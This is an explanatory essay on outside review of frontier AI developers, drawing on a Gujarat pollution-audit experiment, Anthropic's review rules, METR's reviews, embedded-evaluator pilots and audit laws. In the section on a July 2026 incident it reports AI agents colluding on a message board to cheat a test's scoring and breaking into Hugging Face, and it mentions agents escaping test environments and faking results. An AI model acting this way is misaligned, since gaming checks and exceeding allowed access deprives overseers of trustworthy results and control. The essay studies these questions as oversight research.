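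Plants under the new system also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The worst polluters made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator punished extreme violations most heavily. Accurate reports would have achieved much less if nobody had acted on them.

Every plant in the new system got random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed to the improvement. The fixed fee was also higher than most plants had been paying, so some auditors may have been able to afford proper measurements for the first time. The accuracy bonus began a year after the other changes, so its effect can be judged only by comparing the two years. That is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison, since other things may have changed in between.

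### When Anthropic has to seek a review

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains the most detailed rules for outside review that any developer has published. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to obtain an outside review of a risk report only if the report both covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted".

A model is highly capable "if we conclude" that it crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research, so the company judges this condition itself. A report is significantly redacted if the public version leaves out so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge whether the conclusions are right. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each make that finding. Because the Trust has this power, the second condition depends less on management than the first.

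Requiring both conditions makes some sense, because outsiders can judge a nearly complete report for themselves. But Anthropic could redact most of a report on a slightly weaker model without triggering a mandatory review. GovAI criticised the trigger in version 3.0 as too narrow and concluded that the company would still largely be assessing its own work. The Trust can now request a review even when the two conditions are not met, which partly addresses this criticism.

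The first condition became harder to apply in November, when Anthropic told investors that the company had met its threshold for automated research but assessed that its newest released model had not. The review clause refers to "a model" crossing the threshold. If Anthropic treats its statement to investors as a finding about the company rather than any model, its next risk report might not need an outside review. It publishes these reports every three to six months, and the last one came out on 14 August, so the next is due by mid-February 2027.

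Once a review is due, the rules for choosing the reviewer are fairly strict. Anthropic picks the organisation, but the Trust has to approve it. Neither the organisation nor the individuals involved can have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the individuals cannot have close personal ties there. Anthropic rules out teams whose income and reputation depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them. Reviewers see everything except what the law or the protection of legal rights requires Anthropic to withhold. They can publish criticism of the report and of the company's conduct, but not the company's confidential information.

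The review usually comes too late to affect the decision it examines. Management has already approved a risk report by the time the reviewer receives it. The reviewer gets the report up to a week after the board and the Trust do, and has 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it wants to move the review earlier and may require this in future.

Anthropic also commissions a separate review about once a year to check whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. That reviewer could establish that Anthropic assessed a model on time and told the Trust about it, but would not consider whether the assessment was right.

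### What the completed reviews found

Several reviews have been voluntary. In October 2025 METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would sabotage the company's work, after seeing both redacted and unredacted drafts. METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment, but distinguished its review from one in which an assessor builds its own case from scratch. In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of the equivalent report on Opus 4.6, and Anthropic revised the report during the review.

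METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 argument about automated research best shows what a reviewer can add. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was small, the questions were too coarse and the framing made well-calibrated answers unlikely. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It accepted the conclusion only because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

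An ordinary reader could not have found the miscounted answer, and a tester looking only at the model would have had no reason to look for it. METR also published two versions of its review, one of the report as first received and one that accounted for Anthropic's planned corrections, and recommended the first. If METR had published only the second, Anthropic could have repaired the argument privately without the public learning how weak the original was.

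METR did not decide the rating in any of these reviews. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Trust had not requested a review of the August report when it appeared. METR saw an unredacted copy, but Anthropic still decided whether the estimate of 1.97 was close enough to the threshold of two.

### The investigation of the July 2026 incident

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, two METR staff members and a Redwood Research staff member under contract to METR investigated what the models had done. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report.

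Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, summarises the main findings under the same title. About 1,200 AI agents had used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on a test, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason was to learn how the test was scored so they could trick the scoring system. They rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. An unreleased model accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5%.

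OpenAI gave the investigators an unusual amount of material, including about 1,300 transcripts with the models' unedited reasoning, and arranged conversations with staff. It had planned for two days of work on its premises but invited them back twice. They spent six days there in total, according to the opening statement republished by beSpacific (2026). The statement also says that OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

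The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, but they used about $400,000 worth of computing at its expense. They could not run the unreleased model because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident. They also had little time, so they relied heavily on OpenAI's models to read the transcripts. One of those models, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the incident. In at least one case, an AI analyst understated an agent's deception.

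The more serious limit was on the questions the assessors could examine. The agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, but excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in and the quality of the company's investigation. Nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

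The investigation's scope therefore also excluded the question of whether the models had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold, which outsiders had raised in July. The investigators could reach conclusions that embarrassed OpenAI, and some did, but they had no mandate to say which of its rules applied.

METR has since proposed a stronger arrangement. According to The Decoder, it wants companies to track such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The researchers would be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR has documented 44 cases in which AI agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.

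### Assessors inside OpenAI

In September 2026, after Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with the research organisations Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than Altman had promised.

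The largest pilot described so far puts six people inside the company for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the six will examine whether models try to undermine the controls on them during training, testing and internal use, and whether anyone reading the models' reasoning would notice. Apollo considers it essential to have the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

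*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means, though Apollo can report a refusal to confirm. The confirmation rule protects OpenAI from an employee's careless remark, but it also gives the company some control over evidence from its own staff, who may be the only people who know how it reached a decision.

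The other pilots are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on whether OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. Goodfire will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers, so its work resembles consultancy more than oversight. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and can set its own priorities within that run. Choosing the largest run is a useful safeguard because it leaves OpenAI less room to offer an easy case.

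None of the four has the job of deciding whether a model crosses a threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. They may struggle to answer even the narrower questions. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which could prevent Apollo from determining whether the models can act against users.

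### Audits that the law requires

Legislators have struggled to make outside assessment compulsory. According to CSIS, New York's RAISE Act originally included such a requirement but lost it after fierce opposition, while one was added to California's SB 53 in July 2025 and removed before the final vote. Both laws now require developers only to disclose whether they used outside assessors.

The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to use outside evaluators unless their model is similar to one already considered safe or they cannot find adequate experts. The signatory is the first to judge whether either exception applies, so the duty to use outside evaluators depends on a self-assessment.

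Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires annual audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The developer hires the auditor, as plants did in Gujarat before the experiment. Conflict-of-interest rules can stop an auditor from owning shares in its client, but the auditor still has a reason to please a client that can replace it next year.

The audit checks compliance, so it does not help with a developer that considers itself outside the law. If a developer accepts that the law covers it but rates a model below a threshold in its own framework, the auditor can check whether the company ran the tests it promised, considered the results and recorded its reasons, though not necessarily whether its judgement was right. If the auditor finds a violation, the Attorney General still has to decide whether to sue.

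### Applying the Gujarat reforms to AI

The old Gujarat system failed because those being examined chose and paid their examiners. Most AI assessment arrangements share at least part of that weakness.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Who sets the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | The state |
| Gujarat, new system | A random draw | A central pool | The state |
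| Anthropic's external review | Anthropic, with the Trust's approval | The policy does not specify | Anthropic's policy |
| METR and Redwood investigation | OpenAI | OpenAI paid no fee but covered the computing | An agreement with OpenAI |
| UK AI Security Institute | The government | The government | The institute, within the access it gets |
| Illinois audits from 2028 | The developer | The developer | The state |

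Random assignment would be possible even with few assessors. A state office could approve a list, remove any assessor with a conflict of interest and draw one at random for each developer. If five qualified, a developer that would always have chosen the most lenient would get it only about one time in five. Assessors would also know that they could not lose the next contract by writing a harsh report.

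Paying assessors centrally would cost little compared with the industry's income. A 0.01% levy on $40 billion in annual revenue, roughly what OpenAI earns at its recent rate, would raise $4 million. That is about ten times the cost of the computing used to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, though much of the money would go to salaries.

Back-checks transfer less easily, because a model's abilities are harder to measure than the smoke from a chimney. A second assessor could still recheck a sample of the facts, such as whether the developer ran a test at the settings it reported or counted a survey correctly. METR did this kind of back-check when it found the miscounted answer. Accuracy bonuses would be riskier, because an assessor might earn one by agreeing with whoever checks its work.

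The Gujarat experiment was also limited to audit reports on plants the regulator already knew were covered. Randomly assigned auditors would not have found an unregistered factory, and AI assessors assigned the same way would not find an undisclosed internal model unless they could search a developer's computing records.

### Proposals for deeper access

*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an outsider regularly check whether a company follows its own framework. It offers minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive versions, which differ in who conducts the review, what information the reviewer can use, how much the public learns and whether the findings affect a release. The minimalist version would suit a company trying the idea for the first time. But because the review checks compliance with a framework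 the company wrote, even the comprehensive version would leave a badly drawn threshold in place.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues (2026) propose letting auditors go beyond the company's own standards. They define four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lowest, an auditor examines a particular system for a limited time and relies heavily on what the company provides. The second level requires much more private information and covers the organisation as well as its models. The highest requires continuous verification that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. They recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers and acknowledge that the highest will need new technical methods.

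These levels matter for scope decisions because evidence that a decision was wrong is often something the company did not think to provide. An auditor at the lowest level can confirm that the models on a list were rated properly, but to find a model missing from the list, an auditor needs access to the whole organisation, including its records of computing use and internal tools.

Neither proposal requires the auditor to make the final decision. Anthropic comes closer by favouring third-party decisions about which developers must make a safety case. It suggests that standards bodies and auditors could review the arguments under voluntary arrangements until governments set up such a regime. It also says that whoever decides which developers are covered should try to spare smaller ones unnecessary work.

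### Four objections

Critics of compulsory assessment point out that very few people can do it. In 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, investigated OpenAI's incident, assessed four companies' internal agents and agreed to a further pilot at OpenAI. An industry that relies heavily on one organisation would be vulnerable to its mistakes. There would also soon be too few assessors if every large developer needed one each year.

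Anthropic cites the shortage as a reason to limit mandatory reviews. GovAI replies that a firm commitment to use outside reviewers would encourage people to set up the organisations that Anthropic says are missing. Much of the work also needs less specialised skill. An accountant who can read a cloud bill can help establish whether a training run passed 10²⁶ operations, which would free the scarce experts to interpret capability tests.

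Security is a more serious concern, because thieves could reach a developer's secrets through an assessor's laptop. Working on site reduces this risk, and OpenAI's pilots use a secure environment on its premises. Anthropic can also divide a report among several reviewers so that none sees all of it. The extra risk from a few reviewers is easy to overstate, since Anthropic already shares its unredacted reports with at least 200 employees. The risk is larger for reviewers who need the model's weights or training code, which even most employees cannot copy.

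Dependence on the developer is harder to fix by agreement. OpenAI could decline to invite a critical assessor back without giving a reason. Developers and assessors also compete for the same staff, and developers sometimes want to buy the whole organisation. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down. OpenAI's protocols for the pilots include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which help with individual assessors who might want a job at OpenAI. Only a legal right of access, like the Commission's power to obtain models for evaluation, would protect an assessor that the developer no longer wanted to invite.

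An outside review can also create false confidence, especially when readers remember that it happened but not what it covered. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping to make biological weapons did not run on the contractor chats for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. METR published two of its reviews of Anthropic during that time. Both concerned sabotage, so METR had no particular reason to check the filters. But a customer who knew only that outsiders had examined Anthropic's safety reports might have assumed that someone had checked them.

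Assessors can reduce this danger by stating their limits as prominently as their findings, as METR and Redwood did with the questions OpenAI excluded. A regulator could require the same of every assessor, including a list of which of the developer's scope decisions the assessor checked and which it took on trust.
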